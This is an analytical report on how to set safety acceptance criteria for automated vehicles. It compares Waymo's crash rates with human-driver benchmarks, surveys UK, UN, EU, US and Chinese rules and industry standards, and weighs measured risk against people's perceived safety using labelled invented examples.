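ISO 21448, the standard on dangers that arise without a malfunction, lists several ways to justify that limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes where the figures come from. Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good as a comparable established one, so the developer can adopt that system's criteria. Under ALARP, the developer reduces the risk until further measures are no longer reasonably practicable. The choice can determine whether a system passes. A new system with 2.5 crashes per million miles would have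 a crash rate 38% lower than the average human driver's, but would fail GAMAB if the established system were Waymo's.

### How the benchmark changes the result

The next table compares Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, with the human average and two hypothetical careful drivers.

| Benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of it (95% interval) |
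|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.06 | 32% (25% to 40%) |
| Careful driver, half as many crashes | 2.03 | 63% (49% to 81%) |
| Very careful driver, a third as many | 1.35 | 95% (74% to 121%) |

Waymo clearly passes the first two benchmarks. The data cannot show whether it is better or worse than the third. The result also varies by city. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 65% of the human average, so it would be 130% (interval 88% to 192%) of a careful driver's rate.

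It is hard to say how much less often a careful driver crashes. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average rate is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the rate of the other drivers. Excluding the impaired and distracted drivers would lower the benchmark from 4.06 to 2.80, and Waymo's rate would be 46% of it. Care also cannot prevent every crash. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars in 13 of the 64 crashes, and a careful human driver would have some of those crashes too. Halving the benchmark for every type of crash may therefore make it too strict.

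The assessor should name the benchmark in the criterion they write down in advance. Otherwise, anyone who wants a particular verdict can look for a benchmark that produces it.

### Defining a careful and competent driver

A draft amendment to the UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful and competent driver as a general concept and has manufacturers explain how they define and apply it. They may compare the system with a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or do both, and the draft does not presume either approach is better.

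A reference driver is usually a model with a set reaction time and braking ability, but it may leave out how drivers anticipate hazards. Suppose the cyclist hidden by a parked van, from the earlier example, stops in the road 12 m ahead. An automated vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that reacts in 0.4 s and brakes at 5 m/s² hits the cyclist at 4.5 m/s. A reference driver at the same speed who reacts in 1 s and brakes equally hard hits the cyclist at 8.9 m/s, so the automated vehicle passes. But a careful driver would have slowed to about 7 m/s before reaching the van and stopped in time. The assessor should therefore use a model that sets the reference driver's approach speed instead of copying the automated vehicle's.

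The behavioural approach resembles a driving test. *Automated vehicles* reports that British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework for use with automated vehicles. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering the standard a driver must meet to train as an examiner. A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles one junction well will probably handle similar ones well. Software may handle one junction well and fail at another that looks almost the same to a person, so a short test reveals less about it.

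Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, accepts the concept of the hypothetical driver but considers it insufficient without objective criteria that a regulator can check. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing driver models for being built mainly around safety, with too little attention to how the vehicle rides, which it says hinders public acceptance. It proposes a benchmark learned from a large set of human driving data. This could make automated vehicles more familiar to the people around them, but if the data include tailgating, the benchmark will include it as normal driving.

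### Britain

The government published a draft of the Act's safety principles in June 2026. The draft sets the pass mark at the safety level of careful and competent human drivers, a standard that 56% of respondents to an earlier consultation supported and 39% opposed. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation on the draft was to run until 9 September and that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

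The developer can use evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but does not have to meet a numerical target. The department argues that British trials are too small for statistically significant results, that crash rates differ between types of road, and that some local police data are unreliable. Crash statistics would also arrive too late for the first authorisations. The department instead assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a fleet, be as safe as those drivers. This assumption is plausible, but only monitoring after deployment can test it. The government must report on the fleet's performance every year.

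One of the ten draft principles is predictability, which means that vehicles should behave in ways other road users understand and signal clearly what they are about to do. Another is smooth and stable driving. Perceived safety is not a condition, and the department left passenger wellbeing to other parts of the regulatory system.

Public opinion influenced the choice of standard. The department commissioned six workshops in three places, and *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports the results. Participants gave the careful and competent standard moderate support, but many found the phrase ambiguous. They accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average. The consultation also cites a DG Cities survey, which found that a higher standard could increase support significantly. The government rejected a higher standard because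 nobody had defined one and it could delay deployment. One respondent also warned that very cautious vehicles could provoke people to drive more aggressively, which is plausible in mixed traffic.

### The UN and the European Union

The UN forum adopted two sets of rules in June 2026 because its members work under two treaties. Under one, countries approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives these countries six months to object, and the regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Under the other treaty, whose parties include the United States, each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but describes them as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation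 of the technology.

The pass mark combines two standards, the absence of unreasonable risk and the performance of a careful and competent driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, credible simulations, track and road tests, and a process for monitoring vehicles in use. The draft contained no numerical performance thresholds. One clause requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which leaves open what counts as causing one.

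The co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same vehicle. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case could become little more than the manufacturer's assurance.

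The UN rules' requirements concerning other road users mainly cover the vehicle's measured behaviour, such as avoiding collisions and unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to UN News, one aim of the rules is to increase public trust by making vehicles meet rigorous standards, but a manufacturer does not have to show that people trust the vehicle or feel safe near it.

The EU regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its life. Nolte and colleagues found in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) that neither this regulation nor an earlier UN one explicitly allows for broader notions of safety. It is therefore unclear how a manufacturer or authority should treat concerns beyond net accident statistics, such as perceived safety.

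The EU originally limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules to lift this limit, but only for cars that park themselves. Their pass mark is much stricter. They may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their direction of travel. If a child could appear 5 m ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 5 m/s² would have to approach at no more than about 22 km/h. Such a rule is feasible in a car park but would stop traffic on a main road.

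### The United States and China

Sidley reports that, as of March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation setting a safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the ordinary federal standards, such as those for brakes and crash protection. The regulator, NHTSA, can act afterwards if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The main routine evidence is therefore crash reports, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the reporting rules with lighter requirements. Consumer Reports wants companies to report their mileage as well.

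The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers and replace many state rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the draft UN rules, covering technical merit, compatibility with US standards, innovation and data. In October, NHTSA (2026) submitted a list of possible guidance chapters to the UN group, including safety cases, behavioural competence, roadworks and emergency crews. Neither document listed public confidence as a separate topic, but Americans seem to want a strict standard. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 adults, 68% thought automated vehicles should meet stricter safety standards than ordinary ones, and 3% thought the standards should be less strict.

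In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves a robotaxi company's operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates its passenger service. A Waymo filing to the commission includes the DMV's November 2025 approval and a map of the roads it covers. The pass mark is in effect the DMV's judgement that the vehicles are safe to operate there, and the state can withdraw permission, as it did with Cruise. Other parties can put public concerns on record by protesting against filings to the commission, but there is no required minimum level of public confidence.

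China is preparing a national regulation. Its representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. It will therefore probably share the UN's general pass mark and emphasis on safety cases, with more specific tests. The UN draft had no test of perceived safety that China could adopt.

### Technical standards

Three standards help a developer organise the evidence. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case and independent assessment. By design, it leaves others to set the acceptable level of risk, so a vehicle can conform without meeting any particular crash rate.

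ISO 34502 comes closest to a test of driving. It sets out how to derive critical scenarios, such as a sudden cut-in or a blocked view, and how to test whether the system avoids the collisions that a competent and careful driver could reasonably foresee and prevent. The evidence is mostly the system's performance in those scenarios, so the result depends on how that reference driver is defined and how completely the scenarios cover real traffic.

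ISO/TS 5083 covers design, verification and validation across the whole system. The developer sets risk acceptance criteria and uses evidence from analysis, testing and operation to show that the system meets them. All three standards address how the vehicle interacts with people, because confusion can cause crashes, but none sets a minimum rating for how safe people feel.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

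*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its system. The paper lists twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three kinds.

| How Waymo judges the result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Against a human benchmark | Collision avoidance in tests; predicted collision rate |
| Against a target rate, score or level of coverage | Impeded progress; obeying road rules; interactions with vulnerable road users; situations that could cause severe injury |
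| By how thoroughly staff completed a process | System safety analysis; cybersecurity; verification of requirements; handling of software bugs; risk management; monitoring in the field |

Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, staff simulate each scenario with the new software, record collisions and serious injuries, and combine the results. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. For the predicted collision rate, Waymo uses a benchmark derived from human crash data.

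The impeded progress criterion covers improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles, so it includes some events that crash rates omit, such as blocked streets. None of the twelve criteria measures how safe passengers, cyclists or pedestrians feel.

Specialists recommend targets for each criterion, a committee of senior staff reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them before the evaluation begins. The board then considers all the results together. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release before. This lets the board use judgement where risks cannot simply be added together, but the board might also excuse a weak result on one criterion because of a good result on another.

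The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can bar driving in dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or allow more miles in some cities than others. A cap limits the total harm but doesn't make each mile safer. If a new version crashed at twice the rate of 1.28 per million miles, a cap of two million miles would limit the expected crashes to about five.

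Favarò and colleagues all worked for Waymo and did not publish the numerical targets, so outsiders can see what the company considers but not how strict it is. An assessor should ask for the targets, the date the board approved them and every result that fell short.

### When the average improves but one group loses

A system can reduce total harm and still make the roads more dangerous for some people. The figures below are invented.

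| People injured per 100 million vehicle miles | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 12 | 6 | −50% |
| Cyclists | 8 | 12 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 58 | −42% |

This fleet is safer than the average driver and reduces harm overall, but cyclists are hurt more often, and they gain little from robotaxis if they never ride in them. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns in its response to the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

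Crashes in a neighbourhood can increase even when automated vehicles crash less often per mile than human drivers. If a fleet crashes half as often per mile but drives three miles there for every human-driven mile it replaces, perhaps because empty cars wait nearby, it will have 50% more crashes than the drivers it replaced. Assessors should therefore report crashes per year in each area as well as crashes per mile.

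The British draft would forbid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is a useful safeguard, but "disproportionate" could permit some increase. An assessor could set a stricter rule by requiring the fleet to meet the overall criterion without increasing the risk to any group. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists need separate results, since a single figure for all vulnerable road users could hide the increase shown in the table.

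The problem is proving that a small group is no worse off. For the upper end of the 95% interval to fall below the human rate, the fleet needs about

n = (1.96 / ln(1 / r))²

crashes involving that group, where r is its true rate divided by the human rate. If the fleet hits cyclists half as often as human drivers do, n is 8. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about 2.5 cyclist crashes per 50 million miles, that would take roughly 320 million miles. If the fleet is only 20% better, it would take about 1.9 billion.

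A developer cannot gather that evidence before deployment, so it also needs criteria for particular scenarios. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global acceptance criteria, for overall risk, from criteria for individual scenarios, and bases both on what stakeholders expect. For cyclists, the scenarios could include overtaking, turning across a cycle lane and stopping where a passenger might open a door. The system would have to match the reference driver in each one, and good performance around cars could not make up for poor performance around cyclists. If there were still too little evidence, the developer could start with few vehicles or avoid busy cycling routes.

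Checking many groups and neighbourhoods creates false alarms. If ten areas have no real change and each has a 5% chance of wrongly appearing worse, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A bad result in one area should prompt an investigation and perhaps a temporary restriction, but it is weak grounds for a permanent ban.

Assessors should also count how many people still walk and cycle. If cyclists avoid a street because the vehicles frighten them, cyclist injuries there can fall even if the risk to each remaining cyclist has risen. The criterion for each group should therefore include injuries per mile walked or cycled, so that a drop in walking or cycling is not mistaken for an improvement in safety.

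## Using both kinds of evidence in one decision

An acceptance criterion limits measured risk but doesn't specify how an assessor should handle ratings of how safe people feel. The assessor could ignore them, add them to a score, use them to choose between systems that have already passed, or treat them only as a reason to look for danger. The choice can change which vehicles reach the road. The figures below are invented.

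| | Injury crashes per million miles | People who feel safe in it |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.3 | 40% |
| System B | 0.6 | 80% |
| System C | 1.6 | 95% |
| Human drivers | 1.5 | |

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Measured risk alone | A first, B second, C rejected |
| Weighted score with 70% on feeling | B first, C second, A last |
| Measured-risk floor, then perceived safety | B, or A if its driving improves; C rejected |
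| Perceived safety as a warning only | A first, with an inquiry into why 60% feel unsafe; C rejected |

### Measured risk alone

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road-safety offices, wants data to take priority over perception. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argues in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that driverless vehicles should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles". He warns against overreacting to a viral video, an isolated incident or a perception of danger that the data do not support. Human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads, so waiting until driverless vehicles are flawless also leads to deaths.

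Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001) gives a more general argument for the same rule. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma. The US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's priorities with those of its own experts. The public ranked radioactive waste among its main worries and indoor radon near the bottom, while the experts rated radon a high risk and did not rank radioactive waste at all. The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's priorities. A road regulator that did the same could spend years on rare robotaxi failures while neglecting deaths from drunk driving.

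The rule works best for a fleet with a long record on the roads where it will operate. For a system without a record, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside body could run without access to the software. One resembles a driving test, with set scenarios of varying difficulty. The other puts the system in simulated traffic that reacts to it, makes dangerous events more frequent than in reality, and corrects for this when estimating the crash rate. Before deployment, that estimate could be used in place of a road record, provided the simulated people behave like real ones.

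### A weighted score

Under the second rule, the assessor converts both kinds of evidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them:

score = (1 − w) × safety + w × share who feel safe

safety = 1 − rate / 2

Here w is the weight on feeling. With w = 0.7, the scores are

| | Safety | Share who feel safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.535 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.770 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.725 |

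C injures people more often than human drivers do, but it still beats A if people's sense of safety gets more than 54% of the weight, and it beats B as well above 77%. The scale matters as much as the weight. If the assessor divided the crash rate by 10 instead of 2, C would beat A at any weight above 19%.

A weighted score does make the trade-off explicit. With these settings, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of people who feel safe offsets 4.7 extra injury crashes per 100 million miles. Few regulators would defend that trade-off in public, and calculating the equivalent figure for any proposed weights is a good way to test them.

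Combined scores like this are common in planning software, which has to compare many possible paths quickly. Naidja and colleagues, for example, choose a vehicle's path with a single function that combines safety, comfort and travel time. This is reasonable when every path being compared is already safe enough, but it doesn't justify using such a score to approve vehicles.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen object to judging safety by a single score, because a better overall score can hide greater harm to one group, such as pedestrians. They want safety to mean meeting a set of constraints, which will usually include a limit on overall risk.

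Elayan and Kontar avoid weights by looking for options that no other option beats on every objective. This method would keep C, because no other system makes as many people feel safe, and only a limit on its crash rate would rule it out.

### A floor, then perceived safety

The third rule sets a minimum level of safety that no rating can override. If the limit is 1.0 injury crash per million miles, a third below the human rate, A and B pass and C fails. The assessor then uses perceived safety to choose between A and B, or to decide what the developer should improve.

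An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) similarly said that safety is non-negotiable but that passengers also have to feel safe, partly because frightened passengers may intervene and create a danger. This is one person's view, and the danger depends on which controls the passenger can reach. Grabbing a steering wheel can cause a crash, while pressing a stop button in a robotaxi usually ends the trip.

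The floor's level can decide the outcome, since a limit of 0.5 would leave only A. If both systems clear the floor, an assessor may also prefer B under this rule, even though B injures twice as many people per mile as A. Whether that can be justified depends on how many people would use each system.

### Counting the people who refuse to ride

Assume that everyone who feels safe in a system rides in it and everyone else drives. Over 100 million miles of travel, the number of injury crashes is then

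100 × (u × r + (1 − u) × 1.5)

where u is the share who ride and r is the system's crash rate.

| System available | Crashes while riding | Crashes while driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| A | 12 | 90 | 102 |
| B | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| C | 152 | 7.5 | 159.5 |

B results in 24 fewer injury crashes than A, even though A is the safer vehicle, because human drivers still do 60% of the travel when only A is available. C's popularity increases crashes, since each person who switches to it moves to a more dangerous vehicle. High uptake therefore reduces crashes only when the system is safer than what it replaces.

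The same problem affects real forecasts. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an estimate by the American research organisation RAND that releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But only 11% of the people surveyed for the paper said they would ride in a car that was 10% safer. If most people refused to ride in them, the early release would save far fewer lives.

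B's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that feeling safe determines who rides. B results in fewer crashes than A only if it carries over a third more travel. If half of all travel moved to whichever system was available, there would be 90 crashes with A and 105 with B. People also choose by price and waiting time, and some riders in the Heartbeat survey were still not comfortable riding alone.

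The choice also depends on how riders would otherwise have travelled. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may attract people from public transport, which is much safer than driving. Suppose half of each system's riders would have taken a bus or train with 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. B would then prevent 36 crashes among former drivers and add 20 among former public transport users, a net reduction of 16. A would prevent 24 and add 4, a net reduction of 20, so A would be the better choice.

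The calculation is still a good reason to find out why people dislike A. If smoother braking or clearer signals raised its uptake above 60%, A would result in fewer crashes than B. At 80% uptake, there would be 54 crashes, compared with B's 78. Even if the new driving style raised A's crash rate from 0.3 to 0.4, the total would be 62.

The assessor may not have to choose between A and B. If both systems were available, and the 40% who feel safe in A used it while another 40% used B, the total would be 66. Approving B while A's developer works to improve A's driving could therefore prevent more injuries than insisting on either system alone. These totals don't include the effect on cyclists and pedestrians, who cannot opt out of encountering the vehicles.

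### Perceived safety as a warning

Under the fourth rule, a worry prompts an investigation, and the decision depends on what the investigation finds. The worry itself never counts directly for or against a system. Schneider, Ryznar and Khattak support this approach for pedestrian safety. They mapped places that people considered dangerous alongside police crash data, hoping to act before accidents happened.

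Crash counts can also be low because people are afraid. Cho, Rodriguez and Khattak (2009) concluded that higher perceived risk reduced actual crash rates because pedestrians and cyclists changed their behaviour. They recommended action in some suburban areas with high perceived risk as well as in places with many crashes.

Waymo's school bus violations are a good test of the rule. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the Atlanta incident caught on local video also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its bus cameras. The district found 20 illegal passes since August, none of which its drivers had reported. In December 2025, Waymo told regulators it was recalling the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB.

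One video therefore led to the discovery of a repeated fault that had not shown up as crashes. This case shows why viral videos shouldn't be dismissed, but it doesn't contradict GHSA's warning against overreaction. A video can be an excellent reason to check for a problem even though it is weak evidence of how often the problem happens.

The investigation also needs a comparison with human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of illegal school bus passings in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes its updated cars do better than people around stopped school buses. The counts cannot show whether that is true without the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

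The warning rule has two weaknesses when used alone. A dangerous system that feels safe, such as C, may never trigger a warning, so the rule needs to be combined with a limit on measured risk. And if an investigation finds that A is as safe as its crash rate suggests, the assessor closes the case even though 60% of people still drive themselves.

### Should feelings count at all?

The most serious objection is that feelings about safety are biased. The median respondent in one of Shariff and colleagues' surveys thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In another, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Telling people about this bias lowered their average self-ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, but did not significantly lower the safety they demanded of a self-driving car. Correcting people's opinion of their own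 driving may therefore do little to increase the uptake of self-driving cars.

Ratings can be biased, so they should not excuse a high crash rate, but an assessor should still consider them because people act on mistaken beliefs too. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, imagine a town whose residents wrongly believe that their water is contaminated. They show that even an official who relies only on the true risk may choose to clean the water because of how residents respond to their beliefs. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the best regulation depends on the size of the gap between people's beliefs and the regulator's, regardless of who sees more risk. On that view, an assessor should take overconfidence as seriously as fear. Both models are theoretical, but an assessor faces the same problem with the 60% who keep driving when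 only A is available.

Unease may also fade with familiarity. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who quickly went from nervous to comfortable, and perhaps to trusting the car too much. In the year-long simulator study by Beggiato and colleagues, however, discomfort was fairly stable. Pedestrians who rarely meet automated vehicles may never get used to them. An assessor can therefore measure people's unease again after some weeks, and should be reluctant to delay a safe system because of first impressions alone.

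Manipulation is harder to deal with. A company can advertise, recruit enthusiastic participants or add a soothing display without making its vehicles any safer. With the weights above, a campaign that made 10 more people in every 100 feel safe would add as much to the score as preventing 0.47 injury crashes per million miles, which is more than A causes in total. With a floor, the same campaign could not get C approved, but it could change the choice between A and B. It could also suppress the complaints the warning rule depends on. The assessor should therefore have an independent body choose the participants and questions, and test changes in driving separately from changes in publicity.

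Reassurance can also backfire. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. People seem to react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them. A company that promises near-perfect safety could therefore lose more trust after a crash than one that published its actual record.

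The remaining argument is about fairness to people such as cyclists, who bear some of the risk without having chosen it. Sunstein describes a populist view that public fears deserve weight in a democracy whether or not experts share them. He rejects this view as a general guide but accepts that regulation needs public confidence, and concludes that governments should respond to people's values, not their errors. For example, a test can show whether a parent is right to think the car cannot detect children, but it cannot settle a parent's objection to children bearing extra risk so that commuters can travel more safely.

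People exposed to a risk can influence a decision without being able to veto it. School districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026), but Waymo declined. A pause that moved a million miles of driving from system A to human drivers would add 1.2 injury crashes on average. A pause around stopped buses could still be justified until Waymo had shown that its fix worked, because the danger there is not visible in the average crash rate.

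The most defensible approach is to let a system operate only if its measured risk is low enough, and to use perceived safety to guide improvements to the systems that pass. A specific worry can, at any time, reopen the question of whether a system may operate.

### A model assessment report

The report has to connect each complaint to a possible cause and a change someone is responsible for making. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) provides worksheets for this. Analysts list what could distress people, trace it to something the system does or fails to do, and set a goal to prevent it. They then grade the risk by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how hard it is for the person to control. A frequent fright that the person cannot control gets a B if it causes only brief stress and a D, the highest grade, if it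 causes lasting anxiety.

Engineers on a Portuguese project tried the method on a Level 3 car whose safety monitor switches the automation off if the car goes too fast or steers too sharply. They identified 14 ways the switch-off could distress a driver, and one resulting goal was to warn the driver beforehand. The trial covered three situations on roads without traffic, and nobody asked drivers whether the changes made them feel safer. The worksheets are therefore useful for tracing problems but cannot replace ratings.

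The table below is a model first page for system A, based on invented data for 100 million miles in another city with similar streets. Each crash appears in only one group. The table includes ratings for human-driven cars because, as *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* points out, researchers mostly ask how risky people find automated vehicles and seldom how risky they find the drivers around them.

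| Group | Injury crashes, A / human drivers | Feel safe, A / human-driven cars | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 8 / 50 | 40% / 80% | Use of the stop button, repeat bookings, how they would otherwise have travelled |
| People in other vehicles | 14 / 70 | 60% / 70% | Following gaps, tight cut-ins, hard braking |
| Pedestrians | 4 / 15 | 55% / 65% | Waiting times, stepping out in front, number of walking trips |
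| Cyclists | 3 / 10 | 30% / 50% | Swerving, looking back, changes of route, number of cycling trips |
| Motorcyclists | 1 / 5 | 50% / 55% | Overtaking gaps, swerving |

If the system needs a supervising driver, a separate row covers that driver's attention and takeovers. Each figure should come with the software version, the operational design domain, the sample size and the name of whoever collected it. Ratings should also include the manoeuvre and whether this was the rater's first encounter.

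Any of the following blocks approval:

- The upper end of the 95% interval for the injury crash rate exceeds the limit. For A it is 0.43, well below 1.0.
- A group is at higher risk than it is with human drivers, or the system fails the scenario tests for that group.
- The system has a known dangerous behaviour that the developer has not fixed, such as passing stopped school buses, however good its average.
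- The developer withholds mileage or incident reports, or nobody has asked an exposed group how safe it feels.

A low rating does not block approval by itself. But if fear makes cyclists swerve into traffic, the resulting danger counts as measured risk. One motorcyclist crash against an expected five is too little evidence to rule out a crash rate higher than that of human drivers, so the assessor could cap A at 10 million miles until there is more evidence. At its measured rate, A would have about three injury crashes over that distance.

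A redesign is needed when a group rates the automated vehicles at least 15 percentage points lower than human-driven cars, or when several people independently name the same manoeuvre. The 15-point margin is a convention, and the assessor should set it before seeing the results. Passengers and cyclists both rate A low enough to require a redesign. The diagnostic procedure for disagreements then shows whether to change the driving or the information, and the developer may keep a change only if every group stays within its risk limit. A redesign is also needed if ratings rise while people take more risks, for example by stepping out closer in front of the vehicles.

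After deployment, the assessor repeats the measurements on a fixed schedule.

| When | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| After one month and six months | Ratings from each group, using the same questions and including people who refuse to ride |
| Every quarter | Crashes, near misses and rule violations per encounter, with human drivers on the same streets for comparison |
| Every six months | Uptake, the trips that riders replaced, and the amount of walking and cycling |
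| After each update that changes the driving | The scenario tests, and ratings of the affected manoeuvres from new participants |
| After each safety fix | The original fault, counted in the same way as before the fix |

Austin's bus cameras recorded further violations after the December recall, so an assessor should not close a case just because a fix has been announced. For A, the assessor would approve the capped fleet, require changes to its braking and to how it overtakes cyclists, and lift the cap only after the new version passed the same checks.
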